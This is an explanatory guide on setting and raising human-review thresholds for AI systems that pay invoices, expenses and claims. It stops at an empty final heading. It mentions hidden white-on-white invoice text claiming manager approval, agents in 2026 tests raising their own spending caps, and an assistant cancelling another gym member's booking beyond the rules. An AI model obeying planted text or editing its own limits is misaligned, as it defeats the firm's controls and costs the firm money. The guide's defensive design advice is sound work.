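# Review thresholds for AI in financial processing: how to set the limit and when to raise it

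## What a review threshold is and where finance uses one

A review threshold is the value, usually an amount of money, beyond which a person must approve an AI system's decision before it takes effect. If a company sets it at $500, the system may pay a $430 invoice on its own, but a $620 invoice waits until someone in the accounts department approves it. The value can also be an estimated probability that the decision is wrong or the transaction is fraudulent, and a firm can use both. Automatic processing means completing a transaction without prior human review, and a system's coverage is the share of cases it handles this way.

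Any threshold is a compromise between unnecessary reviews and missed errors. A low threshold sends people many decisions that were already right, and checking each one takes staff time and keeps a supplier, employee or claimant waiting for money without changing the outcome. A high threshold lets more wrong payments through, such as a duplicate invoice, a refund for something the customer never bought, or a transfer to a fraudster's account. The firm recovers only some of that money. Review doesn't prevent all of these losses, because reviewers can miss errors.

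### The controls it descends from

For decades, shops used a very similar threshold called a floor limit, which was the largest card purchase a cashier could accept without contacting the customer's bank. In a shop with a $30 limit, the cashier could accept a $25 purchase immediately but had to call for approval of a $60 purchase while the customer waited. Electronic card readers cut the cost of this check to almost nothing, and most merchants now seek authorization even for very small charges. The limit fell towards zero because checking became cheaper, not because small purchases became riskier. Floor limits are now used mostly when the network is down.

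Companies also set approval limits for their own staff by job grade. A typical schedule might let a clerk approve $1,000, a department head $25,000 and the finance director anything not reserved for the board. Vendors of AI payment tools openly borrow this model. *x402 agent spending controls*, documentation from the digital-asset infrastructure company Fireblocks, compares the company's controls on AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user) to oversight of human purchasing, with a per-purchase limit, a budget, a list of approved vendors and an approval step for large amounts.

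The other origin of review thresholds is straight-through processing, which began in securities trading in the 1990s and spread to bank payments. Before it, a keyboard operator entered a payment order from a paper form and a supervisor confirmed the entry. Under straight-through processing, an order goes through without human involvement if it is complete, machine-readable and within the bank's rules. Staff handle the exceptions, which include orders with missing fields, free-text instructions, very large sums or unusual currencies. Early systems were strict enough to be a nuisance, and a typing error could be enough to send a payment to staff.

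Rule-based systems were strict enough to stop at an unfamiliar document, which had the side benefit of keeping odd cases out of automatic processing. A language model will usually read the document anyway and produce an answer, so more of the sorting depends on the review threshold.

### Where AI systems now decide or pay

Accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers, is the most developed case. Forrester, a research firm, reports that AI agents now capture invoice data, match invoices to purchase orders and propose fixes for exceptions, and can send people only the ambiguous cases. Data capture already runs without staff at many organizations. Forrester puts fraud and risk management at an earlier stage. *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) cites an industry report in which 67% of finance teams use AI in accounts payable and 39% have built the operating model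 to do so at scale. The 67% covers any use of AI, even if only to read invoices, so it does not measure how many teams let AI make payments.

Employee expenses are further along in one respect, because software vendors sell automatic approval as a standard setting. Expensify's *Workspace Workflows* describes two switches. One approves expense reports that comply with policy and audits a random percentage of the remaining reports; the other pays approved reports below a limit the customer chooses. The limit applies to the report total, so a company that bears currency conversion fees can pay more than the limit. Customers can also add "agent rules", which *Workspace Rules* describes as AI-powered instructions in ordinary language that review, route and approve reports.

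DeepL, the translation company, describes a refund agent that looks up a customer's subscription, checks it against the refund policy, cancels it and calculates the refund. The agent can pause for human approval, but the business using it has to configure this.

The American Academy of Actuaries' *AI Use Cases in Insurance and Pension* (2026) describes triage in which an insurer automatically pays small or straightforward claims and sends larger claims, claims on newer policies and possible fraud to people. Wrongly classified claims can delay payouts or overload senior adjusters.

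The newest use of review thresholds is in card purchases by AI agents. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software, lets an agent spend the funds of the employee who connected it, under that employee's spending limit, merchant rules and approval policies, according to its guide *Payments*. The Paypers' *Sunrate launches Agentic Card for AI agents* describes a virtual card that adds AI monitoring of each transaction, which approves compliant payments and escalates riskier ones to a person.

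### Limits that firms publish

Actual numbers are harder to find than product descriptions. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* gives "<$1,000" as an example limit for expenses its AI may approve when they are clearly within policy. When the agent is uncertain or lacks context, it marks the expense for review. Rydoo, another expense-software company, gives the example of approving all meals under 50 euros unless a check for duplicates or AI-generated receipts fails. Both are sample settings in documentation, so they show what the vendors consider a reasonable illustration, not what any customer chose. A business may also have such a control without choosing it, because Ramp can switch the agent on automatically for new businesses that keep its default workflows. Anyone taking over a finance department would do well to check whether it is on.

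The vendor Ramp claimed in a product launch that reviewers look at only 10–15% of transactions, which would mean coverage of 85–90%.

The insurer Lemonade reported in its *2025 Form 10-K*, an annual report filed with the US securities regulator, that it had automated roughly 55% of claims as of December 31, 2025. Its claims bot hands over any claim it is "not authorized to settle" and any that raises concerns, so it combines a limit on authority with a test of risk. The bot also declines claims, and a dollar limit is much better suited to preventing overpayment than to preventing wrongful refusals.

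Link, a wallet owned by the payments company Stripe, is at the cautious end. According to its support page, users must approve the amount of every agent purchase with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey, so the review threshold is zero. There is also a daily spending limit that users cannot raise. Users approve only the amount, and they remain responsible if the agent buys the wrong product. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* also requires a person to review each request, and it announces plans to let users set spending limits. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* already advertises the option of approving a budget and letting the agent handle the rest, so it is unclear from the company's pages whether the threshold is still zero.

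Allianz Australia uses AI to prepare food-spoilage claims of up to A$500 for the contents of refrigerators that lost power in a storm, but a person decides every payout. Its review threshold is therefore zero, like Link's, and the A$500 limit only determines which claims the AI prepares. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven AI agents check the coverage, the weather and signs of fraud, work out a payout and write a summary, and then a claims professional makes the payment decision. "By design, payout decisions are never automated," an Allianz executive says there. Allianz Australia (2026) calls the system "AI-driven automation" and says it could cut processing and settlement times by around 80%, which readers could easily take to mean that the AI pays these claims without human review.

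Allianz reports most of the time saving that people hope to get from automatic processing, even though a person decided every claim. A firm whose main problem is delay may therefore not need a higher threshold.

### How much authority finance chiefs will delegate

Surveys from 2026 show that chief financial officers (CFOs) are more willing to take advice from AI than to let it act. In a survey by PYMNTS, a payments publication with a research arm, 52% of CFOs were willing to let autonomous AI suggest when to pay bills or how to adjust the company's liquidity, but fewer than one in three would let it move money between budgets. Doubts about usefulness don't explain the gap, because budget reallocation was the highest-ranked use in PYMNTS's research on AI agents, with roughly 43% of CFOs expecting a high impact and another 47% a moderate one. PYMNTS attributes the hesitation to the stakes of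 letting software send millions of dollars to a supplier or shift large sums between budgets.

Practice seems to match the survey answers. In IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* (2026), Agustin Huerta of the technology company Globant says that few organizations let agents do more than retrieve records, summarize and draft. But the survey questions concern large, discretionary movements of money, and a finance chief could sensibly refuse to let a system make those and still let it pay a $300 invoice for printer paper.

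### An invented company

This example of the trade-off uses an invented company and invented figures. The company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month, worth $20.5 million.

| Invoice amount | Invoices a month | Average | Total value | Share of invoices | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $500 | 6,000 | $200 | $1.2 million | 60% | 6% |
| $500 to $2,000 | 2,500 | $1,000 | $2.5 million | 25% | 12% |
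| $2,000 to $10,000 | 1,200 | $4,000 | $4.8 million | 12% | 23% |
| Above $10,000 | 300 | $40,000 | $12.0 million | 3% | 59% |

A review takes 8 minutes and costs $8, so reviewing every invoice would take about 1,333 hours and cost $80,000 a month. The smallest invoices would account for $48,000 of that cost but only 6% of the money invoiced. The 300 largest account for 59% of the money, and reviewing them costs $2,400. The company would therefore spend $4 on review for every $100 of small invoices and 2 cents for every $100 of large ones.

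This lopsidedness makes a limit based on amount an attractive place to start. With a limit of $500, the company avoids more than half of its review work, and a person still looks at 94% of the money. Whether $500 is the right figure depends on how often the system is wrong and how much a reviewer would catch, and the company has to measure both.

### Why a clerk's limit is a poor guide

An AI system differs from a new junior clerk in ways that affect how large its limit should be. Giving it a clerk's limit and raising that limit as it proves reliable therefore works only up to a point.

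The most obvious difference between an AI system and a clerk is speed. At 8 minutes each, the 6,000 small invoices would take one clerk 100 working days. An AI system could pay them all in a single run. If it misread a tax line and overpaid every invoice by 10%, an average of $20 each, the company would lose $120,000 before anyone came in the next morning, and no single payment would look strange. A clerk with the same misunderstanding would make about 60 of those payments on the first day, and someone would have weeks to spot the pattern. PayPal makes a related point about fraud against online sellers, saying that its nature stays the same but AI may compress hours or days of purchase decisions into seconds.

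A clerk who handled invoices well in March is the same person in April, but a supplier of AI software can replace the underlying model overnight. The old model's results are then weak evidence about the new one, which is a reason to test again. Ramp's agent works from the customer's written policy, so even rewording a paragraph can change how it treats every later expense. Ramp records which version of the policy the agent used for each decision, so a customer can at least trace the change afterwards.

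Invoices, receipts and claim forms come from outsiders, who can include text meant for the model, such as white text on a white background stating that a manager has already approved the payment. People also fall for forged invoices, but a trick that works on a model may keep working until someone changes the model or its safeguards, and the sender can test it with small amounts first. IT Brew also expects manipulation by attackers, though its reporting is more about purchasing agents than invoices. Jordan Mauriello of the technology company SHI blames permissions that staff grant to solve one problem and then forget to revoke.

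Finally, a clerk in a well-run department controls only one step of the process. One employee adds a new supplier, another approves the invoice and a third releases the money, so a thief needs an accomplice. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing, the accounting system and the payment network can put those separate controls under one identity. A $500 limit on each payment gives much less protection if the same login can also create the supplier.

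## Deciding what the limit covers and enforcing it

A limit on each transaction does not restrict how many transactions an AI system completes. With a $500 limit, the invented company's system could pay ten $480 invoices from the same supplier in one morning without anyone checking them, although a single $4,800 invoice would wait for approval. A supplier could therefore avoid review by sending smaller invoices.

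Small transactions can also add up by accident, as they did at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, in August 2012. The program at fault was an order router that did not use AI. According to the US securities regulator's announcement, SEC (2013), the router sent more than 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* describes the 212 as small retail orders. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on order size would have stopped few of them. Knight had set capital thresholds for the whole firm, but its controls could not block orders that exceeded them. It also had not linked the account that received the trades to its controls on overall exposure.

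### Totals, counts and payees

A cumulative cap limits the total that the system may process alone in a given period or with one payee. A daily cap would contain an error like the misread tax line described earlier, because the system would stop partway through the run and staff could notice the error before the rest of the money left. The size of the cap should depend on how much the company can afford to lose before someone spots a problem. The company should also use its bank's reports, rather than the agent's, to count payments toward the cap.

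A daily cap across all suppliers would probably miss the ten $480 invoices, because $4,800 is a small part of a normal day's payments. A cap per payee would catch them. It has to cover a period long enough to catch a supplier who sends one invoice a day instead of ten at once. It also works better if it counts payments by bank account as well as by supplier name, so that invented suppliers using the same account share one cap.

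Limits on transaction counts catch faults that involve little money each time. If a refund system issued the same $3 refund 2,000 times, the $6,000 total might stay under a daily cap, but a limit on refunds per hour would stop the refunds early.

New and changed payees need a separate rule. In a common fraud, someone poses as a supplier and sends the customer new bank details, so the customer pays the next genuine invoice into the fraudster's account. The supplier, the amount and the purchase order all match. A sensible rule has a person call a number already on file to confirm the account before the first payment to a new supplier and the first payment after any change of bank details.

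In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a large transfer to a new counterparty as a case for human judgment. Small transfers to new payees also deserve human judgment, because a fraudster can use one as a test, and once it has gone through, the payee is no longer new.

Since January 2018, Article 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) has required investment firms in the EU to set several limits before deploying a trading algorithm. These must cover the number of financial instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions its strategy builds up, and the number of venues it sends orders to. The firm chooses the figures, though the preamble calls for "cautious limits" and closer monitoring even if the algorithm has already worked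 well on another market. The regulation doesn't apply to supplier payments, but a finance department could use nearly the same list, replacing instruments with payees and venues with payment channels.

### Reversibility and type of action

A mistaken $400 payment is less serious if staff can still cancel it tomorrow than if the money has already left the bank. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a classification of what agents do, with twelve classes of action ranging from reading data to granting authority. It proposes a profile for each deployed agent that records what the agent may do, how independently, in what setting and under which controls. The paper is a working draft from a group around MLCommons, a non-profit, and Hsu is a former acting head of the US national bank regulator.

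| Class | Action | Example | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read or retrieve | Query transactions | Nothing to undo |
| A2 | Analyse or compute | Reconcile figures in memory | Nothing to undo |
| A3 | Draft for a person | Draft an email or filing | Fully |
| A4 | Recommend or route | Recommend an outcome | Fully |
| A5 | Write to internal records | Add a case note | Yes |
| A6 | Submit or commit internally | Close a case | Partly |
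| A7 | Communicate externally | Notify a customer | With difficulty |
| A8 | Transact within bounds | Block a card, trade within a cancel window | Partly |
| A9 | Move funds | Release a wire, execute a payment | No |
| A10 | File with a regulator | File a suspicious-activity report | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 | Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it amplifies risk |
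| A12 | Delegate or create agents | Give credentials to another agent | Amplifies risk |

Moving funds (A9) differs from a bounded transaction (A8) in its cancel window. The company can correct its own ledger in seconds, but once the recipient's bank has credited a wire, the company can only ask for the money back. The recipient may refuse, and a fraudster will usually have moved the money already.

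An irreversible payment doesn't always end in a loss, however. A regular supplier will normally deduct an overpayment from the next invoice, while money sent to a thief is mostly gone. Classing payments as irreversible therefore doesn't settle how large the dollar limit should be. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, suggests that irreversible actions may need human approval regardless of value. Applying that to every payment would reduce the review threshold to zero, but Thoughtworks also argues that approving every purchase would remove the point of autonomy. It would let agents buy low-value, well-defined digital services under fixed caps.

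A company can also create a cancel window where the payment system lacks one. If the AI system approves small invoices during the day and the company sends the payment file to its bank at noon the next day, staff can cancel any payment in the file until then. With suppliers on 30-day terms, a one-day delay makes almost no difference. The delay is only useful if a person or another program checks the file for duplicates and odd totals before the company sends it.

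Some of the riskiest actions have no dollar amount. Changing a supplier's bank details looks like an update to an internal record, which Hsu and colleagues class as reversible, yet every later payment goes to the new account. They do account for actions that agents carry out together, so if one agent retrieves data, another builds a transaction and a third submits it, the profile records the class of the combined action. A finance department could reasonably treat a change of bank details as part of moving funds, and prevent any agent that pays invoices from changing those details.

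Each profile lists permitted and prohibited actions. In one example, a bank's agent for payment exceptions may read, analyse, draft and write to internal records, but may not move funds or contact customers. When the agent tries to move funds, separate software blocks and logs the attempt.

### How independently the system acts

Hsu and colleagues also grade autonomy in five tiers, adapted from the levels used for automated driving. The tiers differ in what the agent does and who takes over when it cannot continue.

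| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | Nobody needs to, because the person is already in charge |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts each time | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when it meets a defined hazard | The person, after a handoff |
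| T4 | Acts within set bounds with no approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside them | The system, which moves to a tested safe state and notifies a person afterwards |

A deployment with unspecified bounds or no defined fallback gets the status U (unprofiled), and the firm must fix it, suspend it or formally accept it as a high risk.

A review threshold splits one system across two tiers. The invented company's system works at T4 for invoices up to $500 and at T2 above that, and raising the limit moves invoices from T2 to T4. The invoices still at T2 need real review. If reviewers approve them by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the deployment as T3, whatever its settings. They add that a well-designed T4 system may be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is unreliable.

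### Enforcing the limit step by step

A company could write "do not pay invoices above $500" into the agent's instructions, but then the limit works only as long as the agent follows them. Enforcement requires separate software that checks each payment before it leaves. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), working with financial institutions and technology companies, published a design for such a checkpoint on July 3, 2026, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, or SAFR. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents in Finance* sets out its parts, which work in this order:

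1. The agent proposes an action in a structured record, stating what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence.
2. The checkpoint confirms the agent's identity against a register of recognized agents. An unknown agent gets no further.
3. It retrieves the rules that apply, including company policy, regulation, product rules and any mandate from the user. The dollar limit and the cumulative caps belong here.
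4. A "disposition engine" compares the action with the rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate to a person, execute automatically, or observe.
5. A log records the decision. Software can add entries to it but cannot alter earlier ones without leaving a trace.

At the invented company, the engine would make payments to familiar suppliers within the $500 limit, escalate larger ones, and deny any payment to barred suppliers. "Observe" needs care because it lets the action proceed and flags it for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore. That may suit an update to an internal record, but with a wire transfer, the money has left the account by the time anyone reads the flag.

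According to Fintech News Singapore, firms can build the checkpoint into the agent, so that the agent produces a record before each action, or place a gateway between existing agents and other systems to intercept outgoing requests. The gateway looks safer for payments because it doesn't depend on the agent declaring its actions. But an agent that also has a password for the bank's website can pay without going through the gateway, so the gateway should hold the bank credentials and the agent should have none.

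SAFR is not regulation. Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, stresses that it is neither guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and that it does not anticipate future rules. Companies including Mastercard, Visa, Ant International and Manulife contributed examples of its use.

International standards are not binding so far either. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among major economies, consulted on 12 sound practices for AI that firms could adopt (FSB, 2026). According to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), the non-binding draft includes human approval for high-risk actions such as transactions above certain thresholds. Hsu and colleagues note that the US federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk. For now,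 firms that want a numerical threshold have to work it out themselves.

### Hard and soft limits at Citigroup

A hard limit blocks an action, while a soft limit produces a warning that someone can override. A human trader's error at Citigroup in London on May 2, 2022 tested both kinds within 15 minutes. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated and later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

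According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. That created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. A price feed was down, so the system multiplied the quantity by a default price of minus one. The field the trader used to check the basket's size therefore showed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected.

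The order system then displayed 711 warnings in one pop-up, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as hard blocks and the rest as soft. The trader overrode all the soft ones with a single click, without reading the list. The hard blocks, which applied to any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, stopped $248 billion. A final confirmation box showed the remaining amount, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

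Later controls stopped or suspended most of what was left. The bank still sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader noticed and cancelled, and it lost $48 million.

Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the value of the whole basket, only a soft limit of $100 million. The soft limit triggered, but because of the missing price data, the warning showed only that the system could not find an amount. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a hard limit since 2013, and the FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled every order. If a system cannot calculate a transaction's value, it should block the transaction, including an invoice in a foreign currency when the exchange-rate feed is down.

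The existing hard limits were loose. The limit for a single company's shares was $2 billion, 34 times the value of the entire basket the trader meant to sell. Citigroup cut it to $250 million within days and added a $4 billion limit on baskets. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Staff had loosened its trigger from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed that setting until after the error, which is why a temporary increase in a limit should have an end date.

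An AI system should have no way to override a review threshold, but an authorized person should be able to release a payment that exceeds it. If the system could override the limit after reading a warning, the limit would add little, because a system that had misread an invoice would use the same judgment to decide whether the warning mattered.

People override warnings too, or never read them. Before the market opened on the day of Knight's loss, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, and nobody acted on them. So the company also needs a hard outer limit that a single reviewer cannot override, in case the system reads $4,800.00 as $480,000 and a tired reviewer approves it. That limit has to be higher than the largest genuine invoice, so it will catch only very large mistakes. Citigroup's new basket limit, at 69 times the intended trade, would have let a $3 billion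 error through. For amounts between the review threshold and the outer limit, the company still depends on the reviewer's attention.

### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

A limit is hard only if the agent can't edit it. In tests in 2026, some AI agents raised their own spending caps. An agent could do this without bad intentions if its task were to pay every invoice by Friday and the limit prevented it. Hsu and colleagues class changes to permissions as more serious than moving funds, which seems right because one payment costs a known amount, while a change to the limit affects every payment after it.

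SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked an AI assistant to book gym classes and move him up a waiting list. The assistant booked further ahead than the gym allowed, because the booking system did not enforce that rule. It then cancelled another member's place, because the system did not check who was entitled to cancel. According to the commentary, brokerage systems can have the same gap if they show an order limit on screen but do not reject larger orders at the server.

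The company should store the limit in a system where the agent's login cannot change anything. Two people should approve any change to it, and neither should do so through the agent. The EU's trading rules offer a model for the paperwork. Under these rules, a person designated by senior management must authorize the deployment of an algorithm and any substantial update, and the firm must record when it made each material change, what the change was, who made it and who approved it.

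An agent that can create other agents can also use them to weaken a limit. If each has its own daily cap, the total the first agent controls grows with every new one. The company should therefore attach the cap to a budget or bank account that all the agents share.

Approvals need similar protection. When a person approves a $620 payment, the approval should cover only that amount, payee and account, and it should lapse if any of them changes before the payment goes out.

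### Decisions the law keeps open to people

Some decisions need a route to human review even if the system almost never makes a mistake. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bars firms from leaving a decision entirely to a computer, however accurate the system is, when the decision has legal or similarly serious consequences for an individual. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

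Its other exceptions let a firm fully automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Many automatic decisions are therefore lawful as long as the firm keeps staff with the authority to reverse them. The UK has loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but people there can still ask for human intervention.

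A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person is added at the last step. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

Article 22 protects individuals, so it doesn't cover an invoice from a company. It clearly covers a refused loan and may cover a refused insurance claim, but a rejected $12 taxi receipt is probably not serious enough. This gives firms a reason to treat payments and refusals differently. Few people will contest a claim that is paid in full, so an insurer can apply a dollar limit to those payments and send refusals and reduced payouts to a human reviewer whatever the amount. That is stricter than the GDPR requires, but simpler than judging how serious each refusal is.

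The EU AI Act also requires human oversight of uses it classes as high-risk. In finance, these include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and paying invoices or expenses is not on the list. Where the duty applies, people must be able to understand the system's output, override it and stop the system, but they do not have to approve each decision beforehand. Hsu and colleagues point out that the Act requires oversight without defining a scale of autonomy, so a lender must decide for itself how much its system may do alone.

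The EU has postponed the oversight duty for these uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. But Article 22 has applied since 2018, so a lender must already give refused applicants a way to reach a person.

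## Measuring accuracy before the system acts alone

Before an AI system pays invoices by itself, the company needs to know how often the system would get them wrong. It can measure this without risking any money by testing the system on old invoices, then on live ones that people still handle. It should write down what counts as an error before the test, because someone who has seen the results will want to explain away some of the errors.

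### What counts as an error

A decision to pay is correct if the payee, amount, timing and ledger account (the category in which the company records the cost) are all correct, and the invoice is neither a duplicate nor a fraud.

Even an invoice that passes those checks may lack an approval it needs. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to trace agents' mistakes back to faults in their instructions, gives the example of a $45,000 consulting invoice. It passed the agent's checks because the supplier was in good standing and the amount matched the purchase order. But company policy required the procurement department to review any invoice above $25,000, and nobody had updated the agent's instructions, so the agent made an error by following them. The company should therefore judge the agent's decisions by the policy in force.

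One workable way to grade errors is by what would happen to the money:

| Grade | What would happen | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Money goes to a thief and is probably lost | Forged invoice, fraudster's bank account |
| Serious | A genuine supplier gets money it isn't owed, or too little | Duplicate, misread total, supplier with a similar name |
| Moderate | The right sum leaves at the wrong time or without a required approval | Late fee, lost discount, skipped procurement review |
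| Minor | The payment is right but the record is wrong | Laptop recorded as office supplies |

An invoice with several faults counts once, graded by its most serious fault. The company should also record the cause of each error, because 200 errors with one cause, such as a misread tax line, are easier to fix than 20 unrelated ones.

Stopping a good invoice does less harm than paying a bad one, since it costs the invented company $8 for a review and makes the supplier wait a short time. The two errors need separate counts because overall accuracy can hide missed faults. If 20 invoices in 1,000 are faulty, a system that flags nothing is right 98% of the time but useless as a check. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) accounts for this in a 60-invoice test, where correct decisions to flag or not flag earn 30% of the score and the share of faulty invoices caught earns another 30%. The rest depends on whether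 the system named the right fault and gave a reason specific enough for a reviewer to act on.

When the system is unsure and refers an invoice to a person, the company should leave that invoice out of the error rate. If referrals counted as correct decisions, a system that referred nearly everything would have an error rate near zero. The company should also report coverage, the share of invoices the system decides itself, alongside the error rate.

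### Replaying past transactions

In a replay, the system processes old invoices and the company compares its decisions with the correct ones. Stampli's *How do AI agents fail in accounting*, a guide from an invoice software vendor, recommends including hard and hostile cases and checking whether the agent flags its uncertainty or carries on. The main advantage is speed, because the company can test a year of invoices without waiting a year.

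A replay can also help choose the threshold, but then the company needs a second set of invoices to test its choice. *READY or Not* (2026) sets out a procedure for approving agents for use in a company. The procedure picks the cheapest rule for human oversight that meets the reliability requirements, then freezes that rule and tests it on cases held back from the selection. A review threshold is a rule of this kind. If the company chose $500 because it gave the best results on March invoices, those results would make the threshold look better than it is, and April's invoices would be a fairer test. The model and its instructions should also stay fixed during the test.

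Replay's main weakness is the record used to judge the system's decisions. The ledger, which is the obvious choice, includes staff mistakes that nobody noticed. If a clerk paid a duplicate invoice in March, a system that correctly stops the payment is marked wrong.

Some old cases can't be resolved from the information in the file. *FinVerBench* (2026) tests whether models can spot errors planted in financial statements, and its scoring leaves out 119 planted errors because the documents didn't contain enough information to reveal them. An invoice presents the same problem when the supplier agreed to a discount by phone. The company should put such cases in a separate category and record whether the system paid them anyway, because it should have asked for the missing information.

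Hindsight can inflate the score too. By the time of the replay, the ledger may hold a credit note that reveals the mistake in the original invoice, and the supplier file may show which bank account was genuine. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test using information it would not have in the real setting. To prevent this, the company has to restore the ledger and supplier file to their state on the day each invoice arrived.

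The old cases may also have been in the model's training data. This is mostly a problem with public tests, but it can affect private invoices if the vendor trained a model on its customers' records. The company should ask the vendor about this, and the test should include invoices that arrived after the model's training ended.

A year of invoices may contain only two or three known frauds. The company can add forged invoices and fake changes of bank details, but it should score them separately, because otherwise the overall error rate would depend on how many it chose to add.

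### Shadow mode on live transactions

In shadow mode, the system records the decision it would have made on each live invoice while people still make the real one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, places this stage after replay and before a limited live release. Live invoices avoid the problems of hindsight and training data because their outcomes aren't known yet.

Live invoices also come with the problems the system will have to handle, including crooked scans and purchase orders that nobody has entered. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), on AI agents in small and medium-sized companies, lists what shadow mode can reveal, including missing data, needless escalations and corrections that employees make without telling anyone. A clerk may know, for instance, that one supplier always quotes an old order number, and fix it before anyone else sees the invoice. The system would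 fail on that supplier's invoices as soon as the clerk stopped correcting them. The same work lists autonomous payment, which the invented company wants to introduce next, among the uses to avoid.

The agent must be unable to make payments during the trial. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, describes shadow mode as running the system on real inputs while blocking every external change and irreversible action. The survey also suggests keeping the recorded cases as tests for later versions, which is useful when a vendor replaces the model.

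Accuracy in shadow mode can differ from accuracy in live use because the system's decisions have no consequences. Suppose the system approves an invoice on Monday, a second copy arrives on Tuesday, and staff pay the first on Thursday. On Tuesday the ledger still shows the invoice as unpaid, so the system may approve the copy, an error it might not have made if its own payment had been in the ledger. Fraudsters also have no reason to probe a system that cannot pay them. Timing matters too, since a trial in a quiet month won't include the year-end rush.

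Some errors come to light only later, because a supplier will complain if it is underpaid but may say nothing if it is overpaid. The company should therefore treat shadow results as provisional until it has compared them with the suppliers' next account statements.

### Why agreement with staff is not accuracy

The easiest score to calculate in shadow mode is how often the system and the staff reach the same decision. *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025) proposes a version of this score. Staff decide without seeing the AI's decision, which is good practice. But the procedure labels every disagreement as a task that requires a human and lowers the AI's score, even when the AI is right and the staff are wrong.

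Suppose the invented company's system is wrong on 10 invoices in 1,000 and its staff on 20, and that both make the same mistake on five of them. They disagree on 20 invoices, with only the system wrong on five and only the staff wrong on 15. Agreement is therefore 98%, and counting every disagreement as a system error would give an error rate of 2%, twice the true figure. The comparison also misses the five errors that the system shares with the staff, which are half of its total. These could be the worst ones, because a skilful forgery may fool both.

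Blind double review gives a better answer key. Two people separately use the original documents to decide what should happen to each invoice, without seeing the system's decision, the clerk's or each other's. If they disagree, a third person, preferably more senior, settles it without knowing the system's decision. The company then scores the system against the final answers.

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, so the third person should recheck the invoices on which the system contradicts both of them, mixed with a random sample of those on which the system and both reviewers agree. Without the random sample, rechecking could only raise the system's score, and the company would never find mistakes that all three made.

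At $8 a review, reviewing 1,000 invoices twice costs $16,000 before any third opinions, a fifth of the cost of reviewing every invoice for a month. Cheaper methods are hard to recommend when the system's error rate is low. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI on month-end bookkeeping from Ramp and the data company Mercor. Three experts answered 1,687 yes-or-no questions about the quality of AI answers and were unanimous on only 89%. Other experts then redid 20 of the test's tasks from scratch, and their results differed from the answer key on 3 of 276 points, or about 1%. The answer key is very good, but it would be too rough to measure a system that is itself wrong 1% of the time.

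### The human baseline

A system with a 1% error rate is an improvement if people now get 3% of invoices wrong, but not if they get 0.3% wrong. The company can measure its human error rate with the same double review, by scoring the clerk's original decision against the settled answer. If a manager normally approves the clerk's work, the baseline should be the result after that approval, since the system would replace both steps.

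Published baselines for invoices are scarce. *MADP* (2026), which describes a document-processing system with human review, compares three ways to handle 100,000 invoices a year:

| Method | Share people review | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Manual processing | 100% | 95% |
| AI alone | 0% | 85% |
| AI with selective review | 15% | 98.5% |

These figures are projections from a deployment that processed 955 documents, and the manual-processing figure comes from a comparison scenario, not a blind trial. They also cover errors in document handling, such as a mistyped field, that may never lead to a wrong payment. The AI-only category includes traditional text-recognition software, so 85% is a poor guide to current models. Still, the 95% is a reminder that people make errors too, and a firm that assumes they don't will set too strict a standard for the system.

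The baseline should also use the severity grades, because a system that makes half as many errors but pays two more forged invoices a month may well be worse than the clerks it replaces.

### Errors by count and by value

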